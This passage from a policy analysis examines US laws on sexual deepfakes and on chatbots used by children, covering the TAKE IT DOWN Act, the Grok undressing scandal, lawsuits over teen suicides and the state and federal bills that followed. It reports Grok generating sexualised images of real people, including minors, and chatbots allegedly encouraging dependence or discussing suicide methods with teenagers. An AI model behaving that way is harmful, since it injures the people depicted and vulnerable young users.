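The last objection was that the FTC would enforce the rule selectively. Trump had recently tried to dismiss the agency's two Democratic commissioners, and in a March 2025 speech to Congress he said of the bill, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Miers connects the remark with an AI video of Trump kissing Musk's feet, which she thinks the Act might cover. That seems wrong, since feet are not on the list of intimate body parts. Her broader concern is sounder, because the agency can choose which platforms to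 investigate, and a platform that fears an investigation may remove sexual satire of politicians without waiting for an order. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is poised to become law* reported that some House Democrats at the committee meeting had the opposite worry, that an FTC without all its commissioners would do nothing.

Supporters answered some of these objections. Slade Bond, a former Justice Department official in the Biden administration, sent committee members a memo the day before they voted. According to Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025), he argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect every kind of harmful image and that the bill had clear exceptions. This is a reasonable defence of the criminal provision, but a weaker one of the removal rule, which has no such exceptions. Ars Technica reported that Bond and other supporters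 thought the threat to encryption was overstated. The word "reasonably" gives them some support, since it is hard to call a company unreasonable for failing to remove what it cannot see, but Congress could have written an exemption in one line. Supporters also told Ars Technica that amendments could follow if lawsuits exposed flaws, though the history of FOSTA gives little reason to expect that.

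### The amendments

Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025) lists the five amendments Democrats offered in committee and the result of each.

| Sponsor | Amendment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Pallone (New Jersey) | Stop people impersonating victims to file false requests | Rejected by voice vote |
| Debbie Dingell (Michigan) | Make sure the bill covered both real images and forgeries | Rejected, 22 to 28 |
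| Darren Soto (Florida) | Delay the law until the two dismissed FTC commissioners were back | Rejected, 22 to 28 |
| Kathy Castor (Florida) | Add the Kids Online Safety Act, a separate and disputed bill | Rejected, 20 to 31 |
| Jake Auchincloss (Massachusetts) | Add his own bill on intimate privacy | Withdrawn |

Republicans had some reason to see the list of amendments as a way to delay the bill. Castor's amendment would have attached a bill that had already stalled in the House. Bilirakis, who sponsored that bill with her, said adding it would "kill" the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act* (2025). Soto's amendment would have forced Republicans to rebuke the president.

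Pallone's and Dingell's amendments, by contrast, would have repaired the text without weakening it for victims. Pallone wrote that the majority refused all changes because it wanted to pass exactly the version the Senate had passed. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate, where a single objection could stop it again. Senators had kept FOSTA's text unchanged for a similar reason. Yvette Clarke of New York, who criticised the FTC dismissals, was the only committee member to vote no, and no Democrat voted against the bill on the House floor twenty days later.

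### Victims' advocates

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of this abuse, had campaigned for laws against it for years. Congress used the group's term for AI-made images, "digital forgeries". The group supported making the abuse a federal crime but did not back the bill that did so. It told reporters it had "serious reservations" about the removal rule, which it considered vague, too broad and poorly protected against misuse, according to OPB (2025). It thought the rule could require platforms to remove a journalist's photographs.

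Gizmodo's *Activists warn newly passed bill to combat deepfakes will cause online chaos* reported that the group also expected the rule to be "counter-productive for victims". Staff who had to clear thousands of bogus requests in two days would have less time for real ones. An abusive former partner could also file complaints against pictures a woman had chosen to publish herself, for instance to cut off her income.

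Other victims' groups, including the anti-rape organisation RAINN and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, supported the whole bill. NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from a network of domestic violence organisations, stresses that abusive partners use intimate images to control people and that AI now lets them target someone who has never taken one. Victims' groups agreed about the harm and about punishing the offender, but disagreed about whether a fast removal rule with few checks would help more victims than it hurt. The House's vote could not reflect that disagreement because the crime and the removal rule were in one bill.

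### Prosecutions and a seized website

The first conviction under the Act came on April 7, 2026, almost eleven months after its criminal provisions took effect. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Only the last charge came from the Act. Prosecutors could have convicted him without that charge, although it covers a harm that the others don't.

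Strahler used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and he made over 700 images for a site devoted to child abuse material, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). Taking away any one tool would hardly have slowed him, which supports punishing the person, as the Act does, and shows how hard a ban on tools would be to enforce. Experts told Michigan Public that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

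In June 2026 the Justice Department also used the Act to seize the domain names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including heads of state and journalists. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey calls this the first seizure under the Act. Italian police had reported the site, American investigators passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention, and French police arrested someone in Nice on French charges.

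The seizure shows that agents can use the Act to disable a site run from abroad without first arresting its owner, a use that members of Congress barely discussed. A judge found probable cause of a crime even though the site's name told visitors that its pictures were fake, which suggests that labeling a realistic forgery as fake doesn't make it legal. However, probable cause is a low standard, and no court has yet tested that reading at a trial over this site. An operator who loses a domain name can buy another, so the French arrest may matter more than the seizure.

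### The FTC takes over removal

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026, and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies reminding them of the deadline, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, Reddit and X, which belongs to Trump's ally Musk. X's inclusion is mild evidence against selective enforcement, though a reminder letter is easy to send.

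The FTC expects platforms to do more than the Act's text requires. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and keep the victim informed of its progress. This addresses a complaint raised throughout the debates that parents reported images and heard nothing. According to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, the agency's guidance also applies the rule to messaging services. Wyden's concern about encryption is therefore no longer hypothetical, even if the agency never enforces the rule against encrypted services.

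The FTC then warned 12 companies that run nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to ask them to remove images. It noted in its template letter that this was not a formal finding. The letters imply that the agency thinks the removal rule covers AI-made images, which Dingell had wanted to put beyond doubt. But the Act does little about the tools themselves. A nudify company could apparently satisfy the FTC by adding a complaint form and still charge users to make fake nude images of strangers. The European Union goes further by banning such systems.

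The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had briefed the FTC before the deadline, welcomed the enforcement and said emphatically in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the Act was being enforced. The record is respectable for a law of its age, and stronger than FOSTA's at the same point. But we can't tell from convictions, seizures and letters whether victims get their pictures removed within 48 hours, or how many lawful posts disappear. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, and it doesn't require anyone to study its effects, whereas even FOSTA required a narrow review by the GAO. When the removal rule took force, Feiner (2026), in *America’s dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, warned that it could help government censors more than victims, but without published figures neither she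 nor the Act's supporters can prove their case.

Supporters and critics had both expected a quick constitutional challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* lists the Act beside state laws on online platforms, many of which have ended up in court. But the biggest platforms, the obvious plaintiffs, have little reason to sue because they endorsed the bill and its safe harbour protects them when they remove too much. A user whose lawful post is removed may not know that a complaint caused the removal, and would have to persuade a judge that the government was responsible for the company's decision. The plaintiffs in *Woodhull* waited five years for a ruling on what FOSTA meant.

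### The Grok scandal

Around New Year 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok replied publicly, often with a picture of a woman in a tiny bikini, and some of the people pictured were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI restricted the feature in mid-January, after governments in several countries opened investigations or blocked Grok.

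Congress had passed its law against sexual deepfakes eight months earlier, but it did little to stop this. The removal rule would not take effect for another four months, because Congress had given every platform, whatever its size, a full year to prepare. The law's definition of an intimate image leaves a longer-lasting gap. A bikini covers the body parts it lists, so most pictures of this kind fall outside both the crime and the removal rule, however humiliating they are.

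It is also unclear who published the qualifying images. The user typed a request, but the software made the picture and posted it from Grok's own account. A prosecutor would have to show that the user, or somebody at the company, knowingly published a particular image. The drafters in 2024 were thinking of a boy who makes a fake nude in one program and sends it around his school. Even a perfect removal rule deals with one picture at a time, after a victim has found it, while a chatbot can make another in seconds.

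A legislature could close the gap by regulating the tools, but such a law is harder to draft. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the tools and says Grok deserves to be shunned, but he thinks the ban is far too broad and plainly unconstitutional. Widening the definition of intimate images instead would cause problems too, because a law that covered every unwanted swimsuit picture would also cover many jokes about politicians.

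### The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES Acts

Two other deepfake bills have had a harder time in Congress. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them, and would settle whether the 2022 right to sue covers AI-made images. The version the Senate passed in 2024 set damages at $150,000, or more if the images were linked to stalking or assault. It passed by unanimous consent that July, a month after Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked it as too broad, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, again without objection, while the Grok scandal was in the news. At the end of September, News From The States did not include it among the AI measures it expected to become law before the elections.

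The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness, whether or not the copies are sexual. The right could pass to heirs, and platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. Record companies and the actors' union support it. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025, and neither chamber had voted on it by the end of 2025.

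One explanation for the difference is that some bills would take money or freedom from groups that have lobbyists. This explanation fits the NO FAKES Act well. A right in one's likeness is a kind of property, so the bill raises questions about who may sell it, how long it lasts after death, and how it affects documentaries, parody and state laws on the same subject. Companies and campaigners dispute much of the bill. Public Knowledge called it "dangerous" because it would make it easier for big media companies to exploit people's likenesses and would create an even broader removal system.

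Although the TAKE IT DOWN Act threatens platforms with fines, more than 120 organisations backed it, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Snap, X and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar’s Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*. For a company that already removes nonconsensual intimate images, the new duty costs little and comes with legal protection. EFF expected the burden to fall on smaller services, which cannot afford to check each complaint. The removal rule is most likely to hurt people whose lawful posts will be taken down, and they do not know in advance that they will be affected.

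Organised opposition doesn't explain why the DEFIANCE Act stalled, because the people it would hurt, those who make sexual deepfakes of others, have no lobby. Public Knowledge supported the bill, and in December 2024 SIIA, a trade association for software companies, urged the House to pass it together with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Both bills expired when that Congress ended. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was reintroduced in 2025 with the support of the president and First Lady, and its author, Cruz, chaired the Senate committee that handled it. The DEFIANCE Act had no sponsor with comparable control over the agenda. Broad agreement seems to have removed the obstacles to both bills, but it did not give House leaders a reason to schedule a vote.

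## Chatbots and children in the United States

American politicians agree about as widely on protecting children from harm by chatbots as they do on sexual deepfakes. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for a bill that would ban AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support, for minors. In June New York's legislature passed its own bill with no votes against, but the two bills work very differently. By early December Congress had still not enacted a law on the issue, partly because members who shared the goal had written more than half a dozen competing bills.

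### The deaths that set the agenda

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented personalities. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, he had spent several hours a day on the app, and in their last conversation the character told him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*, she testified that her son had told the chatbot he was considering suicide, and that it neither referred him to a crisis line nor told him it was an AI. Both major app stores had listed the app as safe for 12-year-olds.

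The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, alleges that she became intensely dependent on a Character.AI chatbot called "Hero" before she killed herself, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, say ChatGPT, a general assistant, discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

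Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In April 2026 a group of parents wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees asking for strict rules, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Some of the parents watched the 22 to 0 vote from the committee room. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's bill, she shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had killed himself.

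The lawsuits led companies to change some products before any legislature did. Google and Character.AI settled several cases in January 2026, and Character.AI and Meta stopped minors from using their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The settlements ended those cases before a jury could decide whether a chatbot had caused a death. Kentucky then sued Character.AI, Florida sued OpenAI, and eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026.

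The families' lawyers mostly rely on old law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists their legal theories, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) predicted that rulings on such claims would set standards in practice while legislators were still negotiating.

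### Evidence on harm and benefit

Many teenagers use chatbots, but surveys disagree about how many use them as companions. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% had used an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or emotional support. Competition Policy International's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) also cites these figures. The 72% includes anyone who had tried a companion once, and some respondents may have counted personal conversations with a general assistant.

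The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Only 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. Pew's lower figure is probably a better guide to how many are at risk of dependence, though both surveys rely on teenagers' own reports.

Ryan McBain and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* (2025) that 13% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found the advice helpful. No clinician checked the advice, and a flattering answer can seem helpful.

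In a rare company disclosure in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people. OpenAI didn't break the number down by age, and the estimate doesn't measure whether talking to ChatGPT made those people safer or less safe.

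Controlled experiments have mostly studied adults. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks in 2025. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more, and no group went without a chatbot. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth ran a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, comparing those given a therapy chatbot with an untreated waiting group. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among chatbot users with depression, far more than in the waiting group. Researchers had trained that chatbot for therapy and were monitoring the conversations, so the trial shows what a careful product can do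 but provides little evidence about Character.AI.

Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Few of those adolescents would have used anything like today's companion chatbots. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every correlation between chatbot use and poor mental health reflects harm done by chatbots.

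The deaths are hard to interpret statistically. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 1,952 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If 72% of teenagers have now tried an AI companion, and companions have no effect on suicide, about 1,400 of the teenagers who kill themselves each year would still have used one. Lawyers could find tragic cases among them whatever the true effect.

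The transcripts are better evidence than the count. If a chatbot stays in character when a 14-year-old talks about suicide, its design is at fault whether or not the chatbot changed the outcome. Evidence of this kind also persuaded Congress about Backpage. It supports a rule about what a chatbot must do in a crisis, but gives much less support to the view that companionship with a machine is harmful in itself. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote that the full effects on children of turning to AI instead of human connection were unknown, but that many studies pointed to addictiveness.

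### The texts compared

Four bills show how much legislators with the same goal can differ. California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day, October 13, 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved the federal GUARD Act, led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who helped write FOSTA's Senate version. The fourth bill is New York's S 9051, in its final version.

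| | What it covers | Main duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Have a protocol for suicidal users; tell known minors it is an AI and remind them to take breaks; keep sexually explicit images from them | Anyone the violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
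| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | Chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Do not offer one to children if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual talk | Attorney general; injured children and their parents | $25,000 per violation; damages |
| GUARD Act (approved in committee) | Companions: chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction. Some duties cover all chatbots | No companions for minors; age checks; disclosure that the chatbot is not human | Federal and state attorneys general | Up to $100,000 per violation; criminal fines for sexual content or urging self-harm |
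| New York S 9051 (in force from January 2027) | Any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language | Do not give minors any of 12 "unsafe" features | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation; damages; loss of profits; destruction of data |

The GUARD Act's ban might not have covered Adam Raine. It applies to products designed for emotional interaction, and according to Medill News Service, the bill separates these from chatbots like ChatGPT, which minors could still use. Senator Josh Hawley's office writes in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that a company whose chatbot urged a child to self-harm could face criminal penalties. However, a prosecutor would have to bring that case after the harm was done.

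AB 1064 had a different weakness in that its ban applied to any companion "foreseeably capable" of the listed harms. A language model produces new text for every user, so its maker can make bad answers rare but can hardly prove they are impossible. The Senate had already narrowed the bill to the worst behaviours, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Newsom wrote that he supported the goal but feared the bill would amount to an unintended ban on conversational AI for minors.

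### California's second attempt

The following winter, OpenAI and Common Sense Media filed rival ballot initiatives on the subject, then agreed on a joint one. The issue soon returned to the legislature in SB 1119, written by State Senator Steve Padilla, who had also written SB 243. In April 2026, CalChamber (2026), the state's main business lobby, called SB 1119 an important step in the right direction but opposed the bill unless it was amended. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

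The new bill dropped the requirement that companies prove they can prevent all harm, according to ArcaMax. Companies must instead assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit. They must also limit minors' time on chatbots and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, CalMatters reported. Prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child or parent can sue. Newsom signed the bill as "Adam's Law" in September 2026. OpenAI, which Raine's parents were suing, supported it.

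Newsom's veto put some of the pressure on the bill that opponents usually would. It forced legislators to replace a standard no company could be sure of meeting with duties that an auditor can check, and the bill kept its near-unanimous support. The law also creates a limited record, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. Audit reports stay confidential, and the public will see only an annual summary from the attorney general, starting in 2028 (GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026)).

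### New York's twelve features

New York's bill passed the Assembly 137 to 0 and the Senate 60 to 0, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, during her re-election campaign. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans features for children, not chatbots themselves as the Tech Times headline suggests, and it covers ordinary assistants as well as companions.

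Some of the prohibited features are easy to recognise, such as promoting suicide or eating disorders to a minor, producing sexually explicit material, encouraging secrecy, or discouraging the child from seeking help. These prohibitions address what the families described.

Others are much looser. A chatbot may not engage in "flattery or sycophancy", which the law does not define. It may not present outputs as its "personal opinions", which could include telling a pupil that it prefers the second draft of an essay. It also may not suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional, so a teenager rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* might not be able to ask it to play Romeo. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior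 begins".

Two of the rules could work against the law's purpose. One forbids using what a minor said about his mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday night, the chatbot is apparently not allowed to consider it on Tuesday afternoon. The other bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what he typed, though asking is often the right thing to do with a child in distress. Legislators presumably wanted to stop companies from exploiting intimate information. They could have added a safety exception in one line, and the attorney general may be able to add one because the law lets her write rules and add features to the list.

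Companies got nine weeks between the law's signing and its effective date. The Business Council of New York State had complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered tutoring programs, accessibility tools and shopping assistants that posed none of the harms at issue. The final text exempts customer service and certain research or technical tools if they cannot discuss anything else, but it still covers a general assistant used for homework.

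### Age checks

A rule that applies only to minors works only if companies know which users are minors. The GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to verify ages, and asking users to type in a birth date would not be enough. According to The Record, the bill would require proof of age every time someone talks to a companion chatbot. The version introduced in 2025 required periodic rechecks, which would be less of a burden, but every adult user would still have to verify their age.

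Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that age verification becomes identity verification, since it usually requires a face scan or government ID. That could deter a political dissident, or someone with an embarrassing illness, from using a chatbot. A database of identity documents would also be a target for theft. Senator Alex Padilla of California, who voted for the bill, raised the privacy problem at the meeting and said the section needed fine-tuning.

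Child-safety groups argue persuasively in reply that relying on users to state their own age protects only children who tell the truth. New York's law tries to address both concerns. Companies must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must immediately delete the information collected for the check. They may accept a user's word that he is under 18, but not that he is an adult.

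New York's restrictions apply to every user until a company has checked that the person is not a minor. Adults who refuse the check can still use the restricted version designed for children, which burdens them less than losing access would. Companies also gain nothing by avoiding knowledge of their users' ages, whereas avoiding knowledge might benefit them under FOSTA.

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. Age checks for chatbots are harder to defend. The Texas law burdened adults in order to enforce a valid restriction, since states may keep obscene material from children, but teenagers have a right to receive most of what they ask chatbots for.

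### A ban or a safer design

Ted Cruz voted for the GUARD Act and immediately called for changes to it. He objected to a total ban, saying chatbots can help children, and cited a Texas school that teaches with AI. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Medill that cutting minors off from chatbots would leave a generation without the skills it needs.

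The bill's definition of a chatbot includes any system whose answers are not "fully predetermined", and the fines are high. EFF, which has no product to sell, therefore expects companies to keep minors away from search engines and homework tools rather than argue over whether the bill covers them. California's governor gave much the same reason for his veto.

Supporters of a ban can answer that design rules leave children in a relationship with a product built to hold their attention. A company can pass every test on suicide and sexual content and still make a companion that a lonely 13-year-old prefers to other people. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, praised New York's longer list of restricted features as "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". That list is in effect a compromise, since it removes companionship features but still lets children use chatbots. No study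 has yet compared a ban with design rules. A ban could send teenagers to foreign apps or to models they can run at home, as the closure of Backpage scattered its users.

EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* takes a third approach, treating chatbots as products and making companies liable when their chatbots injure people of any age, as a manufacturer is liable for a faulty airbag. This requires neither age checks nor a list of things chatbots may not say, but victims receive compensation only after they have been harmed.

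Judges will probably decide which of these methods legislators can use. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's research showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The research on chatbots and minors is no stronger. But the federal judge in Garcia's case declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told Medill that companies would have a "diluted" speech interest in what a chatbot produces. Rules about crisis protocols, sexual material and disclosure look the safest. New York's bans on opinions and flattery would probably face strict scrutiny, the test that California's election deepfake law failed.

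### The House and Senate packages

Chatbot bills became linked to a much older dispute over social media. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In 2026 the House acted first, when its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a package called the KIDS Act on a party-line vote in March. The chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a compromise. The House passed the compromise under suspension of the rules on June 29, by 267 to 117.

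The US House passed the kids online safety package by a comfortable majority, but with only eleven votes more than the two-thirds the procedure requires. According to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), the package would require safeguards for minors on chatbots, restrict private messaging for children under 13 and require age checks on pornography sites.

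The main dispute with the Senate is over a duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) sets out the two standards:

- The House bill requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a short list of harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception.
- The Senate bill would impose a duty on social media platforms to prevent a longer list of harms, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety.

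A company sued under the House standard could point to its written policies, whereas under the Senate's it would have to show that it took reasonable care to prevent the harm itself. The Senate list is more open to a First Amendment challenge, because a post can contribute to a teenager's anxiety and still be lawful and valuable. Platforms might remove discussions that help people recover from eating disorders.

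Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate bill, called the duty of care a red line. Blumenthal said the House version was "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026)). But fifteen children's and medical groups supported the House bill. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, preferred it to the Senate's but thought both had constitutional problems. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, who thought the House bill would shield companies in lawsuits they already faced.

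The fight over preempting state AI laws is milder on child safety. President Trump's December 2025 order asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026), and the House compromise lets states pass stricter rules, including a duty of care. Maria Cantwell still feared that companies would use the House text to have state cases dismissed. Meanwhile, Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that combined KOSA with preemption of state AI laws in some areas.

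On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved four bills, including KOSA with a requirement to "exercise reasonable care". Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the package would also require AI companies to create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. The accounts come from a bill by Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (Axios, 2026) described that bill as an early test of whether Congress could write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge.

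Two Senate committees had each agreed without dissent on a measure to protect children from chatbots. The first would ban companion chatbots, and the second would give parents controls. Cruz voted for the first and helped write the second. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced another bill in June (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced another in July (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). No full Senate vote on any of these measures had been reported by early December.

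Sponsors gain from having their own bills, as expected on an issue where nearly everyone shares the same goal. A unanimous committee vote lets each sponsor take credit without settling whose method should become law.

### Google and the state bills

States moved faster, and by July 2026 twelve had passed some kind of law on chatbot safety (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). In September, an NPR investigation reported that Google was helping to draft some of the bills while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*).

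Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, with some changes. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service. Children can talk to Meta's chatbot inside Instagram and to Google's inside its other products, so the exemption could exclude two of the largest providers while the law still covered small companion apps.

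The bills also narrowed the definition of a minor user. Hawaii's bill applied the extra duties only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. Arizona's bill applied them to "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a 12-year-old using a free chatbot without signing in. Such a bill could keep every provision on suicide and sexual content, and legislators could vote for it sincerely, but it could still protect few of the children they had in mind.

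Limiting who can enforce a law can also narrow it. The most restrictive of these bills let only the state attorney general bring cases. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, said many attorneys general lack the staff and have to ask legislators for money. Business groups reply that private suits encourage frivolous claims. New York's final law also doesn't let individuals sue, although an earlier draft did, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The restriction matters less in a state with a large and willing attorney general's office, and victims can still bring the older kinds of claims that Garcia and the Raines brought.

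Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been consistent about the provisions it wanted. He also thought the knowledge clauses could still go too far, because a company can't confirm that a user is a minor without invading privacy. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google calls for federal rules on disclaimers and self-harm.

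Interest groups on the other side draft bills as well. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's bill, wrote it with the state attorney general and Common Sense Media, according to her office's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Outsiders commonly draft bills and often supply knowledge that legislators lack, but when a subject is popular, few other people look for faults in the result. In Colorado, bereaved mothers were among those who did, and testified against a chatbot safety bill because they thought it was too weak. A campaigner who attended the hearing describes it in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, published in slowtechrevolution, and is angry that senators joked with Google's lobbyists outside the chamber.

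### Whether this is a moral panic

Concern has risen. Legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills since 2025, though that count includes bills on AI in health care. Politicians widely agree that the threat is serious. Hostility fits less well because its targets are a few wealthy companies that, unlike the teenagers in Cohen's study, employ lobbyists and sit in on the drafting of bills. The alarm has not subsided in the two years since Garcia sued.

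Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide among minors, so whether the reaction is out of proportion depends on the measure. A duty to respond properly when a child mentions suicide is a small burden on a company, and would be worth having even if chatbots had contributed to only a handful of deaths. Checking the age of every adult who uses a chatbot is a much larger burden, and a ban on companion chatbots takes them away from teenagers who say the chatbots help them. Age checks and companion bans need better evidence than legislators have had.

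Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence on how companion chatbots affect teenagers. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, a large group of teenagers lost their companions at once, for reasons unrelated to how any one of them was feeling. Comparing changes in their sleep, friendships and mental health with changes among similar teenagers who had never used the app would come closer to measuring the effect of companions than any evidence legislators had when they voted.

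## Human control of nuclear weapons

Rival governments have agreed that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have written very little about what that requires. By contrast, legislators who wanted to protect children from chatbots specified what a chatbot must and must not do. Human control of nuclear weapons is among the least controversial political goals, since no party or country campaigns for letting a computer start a nuclear war. No AI system has ever launched a nuclear weapon, so nobody can settle whether the alarm is a moral panic by comparing it with measured harm.

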